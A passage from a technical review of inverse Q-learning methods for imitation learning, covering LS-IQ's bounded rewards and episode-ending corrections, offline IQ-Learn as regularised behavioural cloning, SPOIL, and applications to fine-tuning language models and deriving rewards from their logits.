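Garg and colleagues compared four distances on LunarLander, using one demonstration and ten random seeds. Jensen–Shannon, squared Hellinger and χ² gave similar returns, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence did worse. They ran this comparison offline, so it is only indirect evidence about online training. For their main online experiments they reported only χ², because Wasserstein-1 was harder to stabilise on complex tasks, though they say that combining the two is more stable.

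A second test suggests that the poor Kullback–Leibler result came from the formula used rather than the divergence itself. Garg and colleagues tried three formulas for the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence. The standard one, φ(r) = −exp(−(r + 1)), did noticeably worse than φ(r) = −exp(−r), although it differs only by adding 1 to the reward. ValueDICE's version, which has a biased gradient, did about as well as φ(r) = −exp(−r).

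Garg and colleagues suspect a problem with the Q-functions that maximise the standard version. The optimal-reward condition suggests a more specific explanation. When expert and learner match, the standard version gives a reward of −1 per step and the shifted version gives 0. A constant reward does not change the best policy if the task never ends, but LunarLander episodes do end. If everything after the end counts as zero, a reward of −1 per step favours ending early. The experiment did not test this explanation.

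### Exploding Q-values

In some failed runs, the Q-values grow far beyond any plausible sum of rewards, and the return varies widely between random seeds. One cause is that IQ-Learn's original penalty covers only the expert's state-action pairs. If a pair makes up ρ = 0.2 of the learner's behaviour but only ρ_E = 0.001 of the expert's, and α = 0.25, the optimal reward, 2α(1 − ρ/ρ_E), is −99.5 for a single step. If the expert never visits the pair, the reward has no lower limit. These values then spread to earlier states through the Bellman equation.

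Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, analysed what happens when the penalty covers both halves of the batch. LS-IQ stands for least squares inverse Q-learning. With a penalty constant c, which corresponds to 1/(4α), and a mixture weight m on the expert's pairs, the penalty is

c { m E_ρ_E[r²] + (1 − m) E_ρ[r²] }

For each pair, the best reward maximises ρ_E r − ρ r − c[mρ_E + (1 − m)ρ]r², which gives

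r = (ρ_E − ρ) / (2c[mρ_E + (1 − m)ρ])

With equal mixing (m = ½) and c = 1, the reward simplifies to (ρ_E − ρ)/(ρ_E + ρ), which always lies between −1 and 1. The pair that had a reward of −99.5 now has −0.99. The distance becomes a χ²-divergence between the expert and an equal mixture of expert and learner. It stays finite even if the learner visits pairs that the expert never does.

The same penalty turns the problem into a regression. An expert pair contributes r − r²/2 to the objective, and a learner pair contributes −r − r²/2. Completing the squares gives

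r − r²/2 = ½ − ½(r − 1)²

−r − r²/2 = ½ − ½(r + 1)²

Maximising the objective over Q therefore means bringing r close to +1 on the expert's pairs and close to −1 on the learner's. For other settings, the targets are 1/(2mc) and −1/(2(1 − m)c). Since r = Q(s,a) − γV(s'), the loss for an expert transition becomes

[Q(s,a) − (1 + γV(s'))]²

This is a squared Bellman error, the usual loss in Q-learning, with a fixed reward of 1. The learner's transitions have the same loss with a reward of −1. SQIL also uses 1 for the expert, but 0 for the learner. If both expert and learner visit a pair, the network can't fit both targets and learns their weighted average. With shares of 0.08 for the expert and 0.02 for the learner, the average reward is 0.6, which matches the formula for the best reward.

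Because rewards stay between −1 and 1, their discounted sum stays within ±1/(1 − γ), or ±100 at γ = 0.99. This limit excludes the entropy bonus, so LS-IQ can learn that bonus in a separate network. A Q-network can still exceed the limit through approximation error, so LS-IQ clips the target network's output to the allowed range.

LS-IQ also replaces the target for the expert's pairs, 1 + γV(s'), with the constant 100. The constant sets the overall level of Q, which the expert data cannot do in a cyclic task such as walking, because the expert never reaches an end state. Al-Hafez and colleagues acknowledge that this changes the problem and that their justification is only intuitive, but it improved performance significantly. It also pushes every expert pair towards the same Q-value, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to recover a reward from Q.

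Because the wider penalty depends on the learner's behaviour, the best policy for a given reward function maximises r + c(1 − m)r² plus entropy, rather than reward plus entropy, so π_Q is not the exact solution. Al-Hafez and colleagues corrected this with another network that predicts the discounted sum of r², but found that it made little difference. One likely reason is that, with c = 1 and m = ½, r + r²/2 rises throughout the range from −1 to 1. The correction therefore never reverses the order of two single-step rewards, although it can change a trade-off between steps.

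### Episodes that end

If everything after the end of an episode is given a value of zero, a learner may end episodes too early or continue when the expert would have finished. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) described this problem for adversarial imitation in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*. GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative, so the learner can gain by prolonging the episode. The alternative reward log D is never positive, so the learner can gain by ending the episode early. The log-odds reward can have either sign, but it tends to be negative early in training, when the discriminator can easily distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's.

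Their example has two states, s₁ and s₂, and a goal that ends the episode. The expert goes from s₁ to s₂ and then to the goal. The learner goes back from s₂ to s₁ once before reaching the goal. With the best discriminator for these two paths, GAIL's reward is 0.69 for moving from s₁ to s₂, 1.10 for reaching the goal, and 0 for turning back. At γ = 0.99, the discounted return is 1.78 for the expert's path and 2.44 for the learner's. If the rewards stayed the same, circling between s₁ and s₂ forever would give a return of about 35.

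Kostrikov and colleagues also point out that a reward with a fixed sign can produce good results without any demonstrations. A high return is therefore weak evidence of imitation on a walking task, where success mostly means surviving. To fix this, they treat the absorbing state like any other state. They add an indicator to the state, equal to 1 after the episode ends, and let the discriminator learn a reward for the absorbing state. Calculating the value of the absorbing state directly, as its reward divided by 1 − γ, was much less stable in their experiments.

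IQ-Learn also sets V(s') to zero when s' is an absorbing state. Suppose that a poorly trained walker gets −1 at every step under LS-IQ's targets of +1 and −1. If it walks forever, its return is −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100. If it falls at once, the Q-value of the fall is only −1. The learner therefore has an incentive to fall, although neither behaviour resembles the expert's.

LS-IQ gives the absorbing state a reward as well, −1 if the transition came from the learner and +1 if it came from the expert. The value after a learner's fall is then −100, and the Q-value of falling is

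−1 + 0.99 × (−100) = −100

Falling is now as bad as the worst way of surviving, and an expert transition that ends an episode has a target of +100 instead of +1. The direct calculation that was unstable for Kostrikov and colleagues may work better here because the absorbing state's reward is a known constant, whereas a discriminator's reward keeps changing. This correction applies only to genuine endings, because when a time limit stops the run, the next state still has an ordinary value.

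Al-Hafez and colleagues tested the change on a toy task in which a point mass starts in one of four squares and has to reach the middle. The episode ends if it enters a forbidden area that the expert never visits. Agents trained with IQ-Learn's treatment of episode endings did not reach the goal consistently, while those trained with LS-IQ's solved the task.

On the *LS-IQ* code page, the developers claim that the method has no survival bias. The example with s₁ and s₂ supports this for the version without fixed expert targets. If the learner already behaves exactly like the expert, finishing has targets of +100 and −100, which average to 0. Moving from s₁ to s₂ is also worth 0, and turning back from s₂ is worth −1, so the learner finishes. With the fixed expert target, moving from s₁ to s₂ is worth the average of 100 and −1, or 49.5. Turning back is then worth −1 + 0.99 × 49.5 ≈ 48, which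 is better than finishing. The learner would finish less often than the expert until the rarer endings raised the value of finishing. Tasks that end only when a walker falls do not reveal this bias, because a good expert rarely falls.

### Random transitions

A single sampled next state biases the squared penalty, and the size of the bias depends on how much V varies between the possible next states. For a given state and action, the mean of a square is the square of the mean plus the variance, so

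E[(Q(s,a) − γV(s'))²] = (Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')])² + γ² Var V(s')

Dividing the last term by 4α gives its contribution to IQ-Learn's loss. Suppose an action has a 0.9 probability of keeping the car on the road, where V = 10, and a 0.1 probability of putting it in the ditch, where V = −10. The variance of V is 36, so at γ = 0.99 the last term is about 35. A reward of ±5.9 would add the same amount to the squared penalty.

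Training can reduce this term by bringing the values of the road and the ditch closer together, which removes the distinction the learner needs. A warning sign is that the values of good and bad outcomes of the same action converge as training continues.

If a simulator can return to the same state, sampling two independent next states solves the problem, because the product of the two implied rewards, (Q − γV(s'₁))(Q − γV(s'₂)), averages to the square of the expected implied reward. A simpler remedy is to take V(s') from a target network and block the gradient through it. The variance of V(s') is then constant during each update, so it doesn't affect the weights.

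But if the gradient through V(s') is blocked, the result is no longer the exact gradient of IQ-Learn's objective, which also depends on Q through that term. Al-Hafez and colleagues note that the original objective gave no intuitive reason to use target networks, whereas target networks are a standard way to stabilise training with a squared Bellman error.

Estimating V(s') from a single sampled action adds variance in the same way, even if the dynamics are deterministic. This added variance disappears when the actor equals π_Q, because Q − τ log π is then the same for every action.

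### What LS-IQ's experiments found

Al-Hafez and colleagues tested these changes on Humanoid, where falls are common early in training. They used c = 0.5 and equal mixing, which gives rewards of ±2 and Q-values within ±200 at γ = 0.99. They did not use the fixed expert target. Each row below covers several random seeds.

| Targets clipped | Endings corrected | Q-values | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
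| Yes | Yes | Transitions into a fall went to −200 | Learned the task |
| Yes | No | Transitions into a fall averaged −2 to −6 | Some seeds failed |
| No | No | Exploded | Some seeds did reasonably well, but returns varied widely |

In the failed seeds of the middle row, the average Q-value of ordinary transitions was close to or below that of falling, as would be expected if the learner had no reason to stay upright. No run used corrected endings without clipping, so the experiment can't show whether the correction alone would have prevented the explosion.

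The wider comparison covered five standard MuJoCo tasks and a new one, in which a simulated Atlas robot with ten active joints has to match an expert walking at 1.25 metres per second. The expert's returns on the standard tasks ranged from 3,300 on Hopper to 12,329 on HalfCheetah. Al-Hafez and colleagues compared versions of LS-IQ using ten seeds and five demonstrations per task, or 100 for Atlas. Fixing the expert targets improved performance significantly. Limiting the entropy bonus on expert states also helped, especially on Humanoid, which needs a high entropy coefficient.

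Al-Hafez and colleagues also ran two versions of IQ-Learn. The first estimates the learner's expected reward directly, and the second replaces it with differences in value, as in the loss above. The first did poorly on Atlas, Walker2d and Hopper, where episodes can end in a fall. They suggest that the second is less affected because it penalises every state the learner visits. For tasks that can end early, the form of the value term is therefore worth considering before the choice of distance.

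LS-IQ matched or beat GAIL, its variant VAIL, SQIL and both versions of IQ-Learn in tests with 1, 5, 10 or 25 demonstrations and five seeds. All the methods ran in the same software framework. But Al-Hafez and colleagues tuned c and the entropy coefficient for LS-IQ on every task, and used the original published settings for the other methods wherever those existed. Some of LS-IQ's advantage may therefore come from tuning.

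### Demonstrations without actions

Access to the environment also lets IQ-Learn learn from demonstrations that record the expert's states but not the actions, such as video of a car with no log of the steering. IQ-Learn replaces each missing action with one sampled from the current policy in the same state. In Garg and colleagues' experiments, it scored 2,507 ± 345 on Hopper with one such demonstration and 3,465 ± 51 with ten, close to the expert's 3,533. On LunarLander the score rose from 20 ± 102 to 220 ± 69.

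LS-IQ instead trains an inverse dynamics model, which predicts the action from a state and the next state. The model is trained on the learner's own transitions, whose actions are known, and then used to fill in the expert's missing actions. The first training examples come from an almost random policy, but later ones are more relevant as the learner's behaviour approaches the expert's. Al-Hafez and colleagues found that LS-IQ did about as well with the predicted actions as with the recorded ones, while the direct version of IQ-Learn did not converge on any task. Models that also estimated their own uncertainty brought no notable benefit.

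## Training from demonstrations alone

Offline IQ-Learn has no replay buffer, so the demonstrations have to supply every term of its objective. With the squared penalty, training maximises

E_expert[r] − (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)] − E_expert[r²]/(4α), where r = Q(s,a) − γV(s')

The demonstrations contain starting states, so an offline learner could estimate the middle term directly. Garg and colleagues found that this led to overfitting offline too, and replaced the term with the average of V(s) − γV(s') over the expert's transitions. The parts containing γV(s') then cancel, which leaves E_expert[Q(s,a) − V(s)]. Since Q − V = log π, the loss to minimise is

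−E_expert[log π(a|s)] + E_expert[(Q(s,a) − γV(s'))²]/(4α)

The first term is the behavioural cloning loss and the second is a penalty on the implied reward, so offline IQ-Learn is cloning with a regulariser. Garg and colleagues note that conservative Q-learning, a method for offline reinforcement learning, has the same objective if every reward in its data is zero. On that reading, the penalty is a squared Bellman error that pulls Q(s,a) towards 0 + γV(s').

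### What the penalty changes

Cloning leaves the overall level of Q in each state arbitrary. The penalty removes this freedom by linking the level in one state to the level in the next. In one recorded transition, the driver holds the wheel and the car stays centred. With Q-values of 2, 0 and −1, γ = 0.9 and α = 1, the implied reward for holding is about 0.05 and the penalty is less than 0.001. Adding 10 to all three Q-values raises the reward to 1.05 and the penalty to 0.27. Lowering the original values by 0.47 instead reduces the penalty to zero and V to 1.70.

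In another recorded transition, the driver steers left and the car moves from off-centre to centred. If the policy gives that action a probability of 0.8, the implied reward is V(off-centre) + log 0.8 − 0.9 × 1.70, which is zero when V(off-centre) is 1.75. The level in the centred state thus determines the best level in the off-centre state. Setting every reward to zero gives

V(s) = −log π(a|s) + γV(s')

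so V becomes the discounted sum of the cloning losses along the rest of the demonstration.

This calculation works for any action probabilities, which limits the penalty's effect. Suppose Q is a table, the dynamics are deterministic, and the expert always takes the same action in a given state. The levels can then absorb the whole penalty for any policy, so the best policy in the recorded states is the same as for cloning. Random dynamics add the variance penalty described earlier, but a perfect clone with V = 0 in every recorded state still has a loss of zero. The implied reward can therefore be zero everywhere on the demonstrations, even when the policy is right.

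The penalty does affect the policy if the expert varies its actions. In the example with one state and two actions, both rewards depend on a single level, and no level makes both zero, so IQ-Learn fell short of the expert's 90%. If the two actions led to different states, the levels of those states could offset some of the difference.

A neural network shares its weights across states, so it can't adjust each level separately. As a result, the penalty influences which function training finds among the many that fit the demonstrations, and so how the policy acts in states outside the data. With a consistent expert, any real advantage over cloning has to come from this effect.

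### What expert data cannot supply

This loss uses only the next state of each recorded transition as information about the dynamics. An action the expert did not take affects the loss only through V(s), regardless of where it would have led. A state the expert never reached, such as s₂ in the Loop MDP, does not appear in the loss.

No other offline loss could supply the missing information either. Suppose two cars behave identically in every recorded transition. Near the kerb, where the expert never drove, steering left returns the first car to its lane but makes the second one skid. The demonstrations are the same for both cars, so an offline method has no basis for treating them differently. It can do better than a guess only if it assumes something not in the data, such as a limit on the complexity of the policy or the values.

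In *Strictly Batch Imitation Learning by Energy-based Distribution Matching* (2020), Jarrett, Bica and van der Schaar proposed EDM, a method that tries to get more out of the same data. They gave healthcare as an example of a field where live experiments are costly. EDM trains one network as a joint model of states and actions. As in cloning, the differences between the network's outputs in a state give the policy. EDM also uses the overall level of those outputs to estimate how often the state occurs. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues object to this method in *A Critique of Strictly Batch Imitation Learning* (2021).

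Swamy and colleagues argue that this estimated distribution of states may be unrelated to the states the policy would actually visit. They also construct examples in which sharing parameters between the two models makes the estimate of the expert's policy inconsistent, so it need not approach the right answer as the data grow. Behavioural cloning is consistent in these examples.

The first objection applies less to IQ-Learn, because it ties the levels to recorded next states instead of treating them as visit frequencies. But with a fixed α, its estimate of a stochastic policy is also inconsistent.

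### The 2021 results

Offline IQ-Learn nevertheless did well in Garg and colleagues' tests on three simulated control tasks with discrete actions: CartPole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), Acrobot (swinging up a two-link arm) and LunarLander. The experts were trained agents. For each run, Garg and colleagues drew 1, 3, 7, 10 or 15 trajectories from a pool of 1,000 and kept only every 20th step, or every 5th in LunarLander, so a 500-step CartPole episode supplied 25 state-action pairs. They trained each method until it converged, measured its average return over 300 episodes, and repeated this for ten seeds.

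With a single trajectory, IQ-Learn matched the expert on Acrobot and came close on CartPole. Garg and colleagues report that on all three tasks it strongly outperformed cloning, EDM, ValueDICE and AVRIL, a variational method that infers a distribution over rewards. All the methods used networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. IQ-Learn's best entropy coefficient was 0.01 or 0.001, depending on the task.

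Dropping most of the steps also removes most of the links between levels. Even if each remaining step keeps its true next state, that state is usually not the start of another remaining step. In a table, its value could then cancel the implied reward, so the penalty would link almost none of the levels. The results are therefore better evidence that the penalty helps a network generalise from very few points than that IQ-Learn reconstructs the task's dynamics.

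Garg and colleagues tested the role of the dynamics offline on CartPole, with one trajectory, by setting γ to zero, which removes the next state from the loss. Training was stable and converged with γ = 0.99, but with γ = 0 it was unstable and the return fell sharply as training continued.

They conclude that the dynamics help with learning. But the version with γ = 0 is not ordinary cloning, because its penalty becomes Q(s,a)²/(4α). This pulls the Q-value of each recorded action towards zero separately, whereas at γ = 0.99 shifting all the Q-values by the same amount barely increases the penalty. The test therefore compares two regularisers, and the one that includes the next state worked better on this task. A more direct test would keep γ at 0.99 and pair each recorded action with a next state drawn at random from the data. If training remained stable, the benefit would not depend on the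 true dynamics.

### SPOIL: assuming structure in the values

*Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*, by Moulin, Neu and Viano, presents SPOIL (saddle-point offline imitation learning). The method assumes that a known class of functions contains the true values of the learner's own policies. It does not need a policy class that contains the expert's policy, so the expert can be arbitrarily complicated and may even change its behaviour over time.

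SPOIL measures the mismatch between a policy and the expert, as judged by a function Q:

M(π,Q) = E_expert[Q(s,a) − Σₐ' π(a'|s) Q(s,a')]

This is the average amount by which Q rates the expert's action above the policy's own choice in the same state. Let Q^π(s,a) now be the expected discounted true reward from taking action a and then following π, without entropy, and let V^π(s) be its average over the policy's actions. Using the Bellman equation for Q^π gives

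M(π,Q^π) = E_expert[r + γV^π(s') − V^π(s)] = E_ρ_E[r] − E_ρ[r]

The last step uses the same cancellation along a run as IQ-Learn does. So M(π,Q^π) is exactly the gap between the expert's and the learner's average reward per step, and measuring it requires only states the expert visited.

The learner can't calculate Q^π, because the true reward is hidden. But if Q^π belongs to the known class, the largest mismatch over that class is at least as large as the true gap. SPOIL therefore looks for a policy that makes this largest mismatch small. It starts from a uniformly random policy and repeats two updates:

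1. The critic update chooses the Q in the class with the largest M(π,Q) on the demonstrations.
2. The actor update multiplies the probability of each action by exp(ηQ(s,a)), where η is a step size, and rescales the results to add up to one.

For example, suppose the expert always holds the wheel, and the critic scores holding 1 and steering left or right −1. With η = 0.5, the first actor update raises the probability of holding from 0.33 to 0.58. After K rounds, SPOIL returns one of its K policies at random.

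The next state does not appear in M, so SPOIL uses even less of the recorded dynamics than IQ-Learn does. Its advantage depends on restricting the class of Q-functions. If the class contained every function with values between −B and B, SPOIL would be behavioural cloning with a different loss, because the largest mismatch, which it minimises, would be B times the sum of the absolute differences between the expert's and the policy's action probabilities, averaged over the expert's states.

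With a restricted class of rewards, a policy can have no mismatch and still act differently from the expert. Moulin and colleagues describe a problem with a single state, where each action has a number and the reward is proportional to that number. If the numbers are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the expert chooses action x with probability proportional to exp(x²), it takes each of the two extreme actions 47% of the time and its average number is zero. A uniformly random policy has the same average and so the same expected reward.

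### The objection to IQ-Learn's objective

Without the entropy and the reward penalty, IQ-Learn's J(π,Q) is the same function as M(π,Q). The two methods solve it in opposite orders. IQ-Learn first finds the best policy for a given Q, which without entropy takes the action with the highest value. What remains to maximise is

E_expert[Q(s,a) − max over a' of Q(s,a')]

This function has a sharp corner wherever two actions tie for the highest value. This kind of nonsmoothness is behind the objection that IQ-Learn relies heavily on regularisation. A constant Q also attains the function's maximum of zero, so maximising it need not produce a useful policy. Moulin and colleagues also see no clear way to infer the return of IQ-Learn's policy from the value of its objective. With SPOIL, if the assumption about values holds, the loss of return is at most the largest mismatch, apart from sampling error.

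Entropy smooths the corners by an amount that depends on its coefficient, τ. With two actions, the curvature of the soft value as one Q-value changes peaks at 1/(4τ), which is 0.25 at τ = 1 and 25 at τ = 0.01. The objection is therefore more serious at the small coefficients that Garg and colleagues used than in the derivation, where τ was 1.

### How much data SPOIL needs

If the values of every policy are linear in d known features, the number of state-action pairs that SPOIL needs for a gap of order ε in average reward per step is of order

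d / ((1 − γ)² ε²)

apart from a logarithmic factor. The bound contains no measure of the expert's complexity. With 7 features, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, it comes to 70,000 pairs before constants, or about two hours of driving at ten steps a second. The pairs should also be independent samples, which consecutive steps are not. For a small data set, the guarantee is no more usable than those for cloning.

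For a general class of Q-functions, the requirement is of order

log A × log N / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε⁴)

where A is the number of actions and N, the covering number, is how many functions it takes to approximate the whole class to a given precision. Halving ε now takes 16 times as much data instead of four. The extra cost comes from the actor, whose policy depends on the sum of all the Q-functions chosen so far. A sum of linear functions is still linear, so in the linear case the policy always has d parameters. In the general case, the policy grows more complex every round, and with n samples the error is of order 1/√K + √(K/n). More rounds reduce the first part but increase the second.

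### SPOIL against cloning and IQ-Learn

To test the linear version, Moulin and colleagues generated a random environment with 500 states, 1,000 actions and 7 features. One expert was the soft-optimal policy, which 7 parameters describe completely. The other was a three-layer neural network trained to imitate the first. SPOIL did well with both experts. Cloning did much worse with the network expert, even though its policy class contained that expert. The clone gave the recorded actions a probability of almost 1, so poor optimisation was not the reason. If the expert's choices were noticeably random, a fit that close suggests the clone had memorised them.

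The environment was designed to meet SPOIL's assumption, and SPOIL had the 7 features, so a clone with 7 parameters would have been a more informative comparison. If the clone's log π is linear in the features, apart from the normalising term, the gradient of the cloning loss is the policy's average features minus the expert's, both measured in the expert's states. Training the clone until that gradient is zero makes M zero on the demonstrations for every linear Q, which is SPOIL's criterion. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of knowing the right features more clearly than any benefit of the two updates.

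Moulin and colleagues concede that SPOIL outperformed behavioural cloning because the environment was much simpler than the policy class. They add that it is not unusual for the policy class to be simpler than the environment, and that cloning should then work better. For example, a driver may follow a simple rule on a road where the consequences of each action are hard to describe.

They also compared neural-network versions on CartPole, Acrobot and LunarLander, using Garg and colleagues' expert data with the same thinning of steps and ten seeds. SPOIL performed about as well as IQ-Learn and better than cloning. However, they replaced the full critic update with a single gradient step, and their proof relies on the full update, so the guarantee does not apply here. They scored each method by the best policy it found, which an offline learner couldn't identify without running the candidates.

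SPOIL needs a class that contains the values of every policy it generates, which also restricts the dynamics. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, prove that a weaker assumption, that the class contains the values of the expert's policy, is not enough offline. They construct two-step problems with about X states and a class of two Q-functions, one of which is always correct for the expert. Any offline method still needs on the order of X/ε demonstrations in the worst case, where ε is the acceptable loss of return.

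A learner that matches the expert's return but not its actions can reach states the expert never visited. Viano and colleagues' method, OVI, addresses this difficulty by querying the expert for actions in states the learner reaches. In the problems from their proof, one such query outside the expert's usual states is enough.

In the experiments, the expert's hidden layers had 64 units and the learners' had between 2 and 64. The offline methods received ten trajectories, and each result is an average over 50 seeds. Behavioural cloning did well in all four control tasks when the learner's network was as wide as the expert's, but got worse as the network shrank. OVI declined least, and SPOIL generally declined faster, especially on CartPole and Acrobot. Someone with a fixed set of demonstrations can't use OVI, but can usually train a wider network.

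## Training language models on demonstrations with a reward penalty

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the text so far, including the prompt, and the action is the next token. At each position the network outputs a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a softmax turns these numbers into probabilities. The logits therefore serve as Q and determine V. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of each token in a set of example responses, so it is behavioural cloning.

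Offline IQ-Learn is easier to apply to text than to driving. Choosing a token appends it to the text, so each action leads to exactly one next state, and the squared penalty has no bias from random transitions. The vocabulary is finite, so V can be computed without a second network. Fine-tuning already computes the logits at every position of a recorded response in one pass, which gives the exact V at the next position under the current weights. The text that would follow from a token the expert didn't choose is also known exactly, but the demonstrations don't show how the expert would have continued it.

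### The penalty on one token

Suppose a vocabulary of three tokens has logits of 2, 0 and −1 at some position, and the demonstration contains the first token. V is 2.17, so the log-loss is 2.17 − 2 = 0.17. If V at the next position is 1.5 and γ = 1, the implied reward for the token is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. With α = 0.5, the penalty r²/(4α) is 0.125.

Adding 1 to all three logits at this position alone leaves the probabilities and the log-loss unchanged, so ordinary fine-tuning does not limit such shifts. But the shift raises the implied reward to 1.5 and the penalty to 1.125. It also raises V at this position by 1, which lowers the implied reward of the previous token by 1.

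If each prompt has only one recorded response, shifting the levels of the logits can remove the whole penalty without changing the model's probabilities, as with a driver who always takes the same action in a given state. Any benefit from the penalty must then come from how the network generalises to other texts. Two responses to the same prompt share the value at the prompt, so with γ = 1 their rewards can all be zero only if the model makes both responses equally likely.

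*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) makes a broader case for inverse reinforcement learning. It writes the problem as fine-tuning with the added constraint that the policy be optimal for some reward. It also claims that behavioural cloning usually generalises worse, citing a loss that grows with the square of the sequence length. But the constraint affects the result only if something limits the reward, and the quadratic growth is a worst case that need not occur when a network uses the same parameters at every step. The case for inverse reinforcement learning therefore has to rest on experiments.

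### Fine-tuning with the penalty

The most extensive test comes from Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They fine-tuned two kinds of Google model: T5, with between 250 million and 3 billion parameters, and the "Gecko" version of PaLM 2. The tasks were summarising news articles (XSUM) and online posts (TLDR), solving mathematical word problems (GSM8k), and translating from English to German (WMT22). Their penalty coefficient, λ, corresponds to 1/(4α), so the example above has λ = 0.5. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary fine-tuning.

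Pretraining leaves the level of the logits at each position arbitrary, so the implied rewards can be far from zero when the penalty first applies. Wulfmeier and colleagues began with brief ordinary fine-tuning, then trained all the weights on the combined loss. They found no need for a separate network to correct the levels.

On the T5 models, the penalty improved task performance slightly, most clearly in mathematics, and increased diversity by more. The measure of diversity was Self-BLEU, which scores how similar a model's outputs are to one another. The comparison included fine-tuning with an entropy bonus at each token, since that is a way to get varied outputs with less computation. At higher strengths, this bonus sharply reduced task performance, so IQ-Learn offered a better trade-off between quality and diversity.

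On PaLM 2, IQ-Learn's advantage was greatest at low sampling temperatures, where the model mostly picks its most likely tokens. In the translation experiments, training with the penalty beat ordinary fine-tuning at all seven strengths from 0.05 to 1. Test scores ranged from 33.7 to 35.7 BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, compared with 32.3 without the penalty. The strength that scored best on separate development data, λ = 0.5, scored 34.6 on the test set.

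On small subsets of XSUM, ordinary fine-tuning overfitted and its performance fell as training continued, while IQ-Learn's did not. An entropy bonus did not prevent the decline. We would expect these results if the penalty acts mainly as a regulariser. Wulfmeier and colleagues put more weight on the sequential structure of the task, and they found larger gains when the target texts were longer. Their experiments do not separate the two explanations. As with CartPole, a test with randomly chosen next states would help.

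GAIL was much harder to train. The T5 versions had to start from a fine-tuned model, and on XSUM they also needed the cloning loss during training. On PaLM 2, it was very difficult to stabilise. A language model can end an episode at any point by choosing the end token, so the sign of the reward matters even more than it does for a walker. Negative rewards taught the model to stop immediately, while positive rewards often made it write until it reached the length limit.

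The table gives the time for one update, in milliseconds. The last column gives the extra time for sampling new text, which online training requires.

| Model | Fine-tuning | Offline IQ-Learn | GAIL | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 189 | 196 | 451 | 443 |
| T5-large | 422 | 606 | 1,064 | 1,345 |
| T5-XL | 1,031 | 1,355 | 1,410 | 1,823 |

The offline penalty added between 4% and 44% to an update. These figures may overstate the increase because the inverse reinforcement learning methods used larger batches.

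Online IQ-Learn produced more varied text than the offline version on GSM8k but hardly improved accuracy. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that accuracy hardly improved because the model can't take back a wrong token, and they illustrate this with a toy maze. When the agent could return to its path after a mistake, online training raised its success rate by more than 11% over offline training. When it could not return, the difference was much smaller and within the margin of error.

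### Adding a backspace

Cundy and Ermon (2023), who also co-wrote IQ-Learn, had already added a backspace action to a language model in *SequenceMatch*. The action deletes the previous token, so a model that has written a wrong digit can return to the state before the mistake. Their loss is the online IQ-Learn loss with the penalty applied to both the demonstrations and the model's own text, as in LS-IQ.

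Ordinary text contains no backspaces, so Cundy and Ermon inserted a wrong token followed by a backspace at random points in the demonstrations. The model was still trained to predict the correct token where the wrong one appeared, so it learned to delete errors without learning to make them. Training began with behavioural cloning alone, and the cloning loss still made up a fifth of the final loss.

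Cundy and Ermon fine-tuned Llama-2-7b, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 5,000 sums in different number bases. SequenceMatch solved 85–90% of the test questions and beat both ordinary fine-tuning and a behavioural clone trained on the same data with backspaces. Without inserted errors, the improvement was small. In four examples where Cundy and Ermon started the answer with wrong digits, the model deleted them every time, but only two of its final answers match the listed solutions. The accuracy figures come from two training runs and 200 test questions, so small differences are unreliable.

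Multiplication was harder. With the higher rate of inserted errors, SequenceMatch solved 56%, compared with 50% for the clone and 49% for ordinary fine-tuning.

For free text, the models were trained on web pages and their continuations were compared with real ones using MAUVE, which measures the similarity between two collections of text and is 1 for a perfect match. SequenceMatch scored 0.91 and ordinary fine-tuning 0.85. A behavioural clone with the backspace action scored 0.84, so adding this action did not help without the new loss. Unlikelihood training, which penalises repetition directly, scored 0.89, close to SequenceMatch given the error margins of ±0.02. SequenceMatch was slightly worse at predicting the next token of real text, as expected, since it optimises a different objective.

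Sampling and the more complex loss made each training step on web text take about 8.1 units of time, compared with 1.5 for ordinary fine-tuning. On the much shorter arithmetic answers, each step took less than twice as long. SequenceMatch is therefore most worth using when an error is easy to recognise once the model has written it and harmful if left uncorrected.

### A reward in ordinary logits

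The experiments above add a penalty to get a better policy. A separate claim is that an ordinary language model, trained without the penalty, already contains a useful reward. This is of interest partly because the usual alternative is to train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses, which are difficult to collect. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) lists noise, ambiguity, labelling costs and privacy among the problems.

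Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, start from the fact that IQ-Learn without a reward penalty is behavioural cloning, which for text is next-token prediction. The trained model's logits are therefore a solution for Q, and the inverse soft Bellman operator gives what they call the endogenous reward:

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s')

Their formula also includes an entropy coefficient, set to 1 here. When the rewards are summed over a complete response, the values at intermediate positions cancel. If V is zero after the response ends, the total reward is the log-probability of the response plus V at the prompt.

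*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) states that this result assumes token transitions are deterministic and the training data are near-optimal demonstrations. The first assumption is true of text generation, but the second is much less plausible for a model trained on web pages, where a common misconception may appear more often than its correction and so receive a higher reward.

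The logits are not the only solution, although *LC-ERD* (2026), which takes up the same argument, concludes that they inherently are soft Q-functions. Adding 1 to every logit at one position gives another solution with the same likelihood but different token rewards. Next-token prediction therefore determines how two responses to the same prompt compare in total reward, but leaves the rewards of individual tokens arbitrary.

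### How Li, Xu and colleagues tested it

The first test used RM-Bench, a benchmark in which a reward model must pick the better of two responses. Li, Xu and colleagues added up the endogenous reward over each response and chose the one with the higher total. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the language model, this method chose correctly 70.2% of the time. The best of four reward models trained on preferences scored 70.1%, and three methods that prompt the same language model for a judgement scored between 44.2% and 64.6%.

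The average conceals large differences between subjects:

| Subject | Endogenous reward | Best-scoring trained model overall |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 84.7% | 69.5% |
| Mathematics | 56.7% | 60.6% |
| Code | 53.2% | 54.5% |
| Safety | 91.2% | 95.7% |

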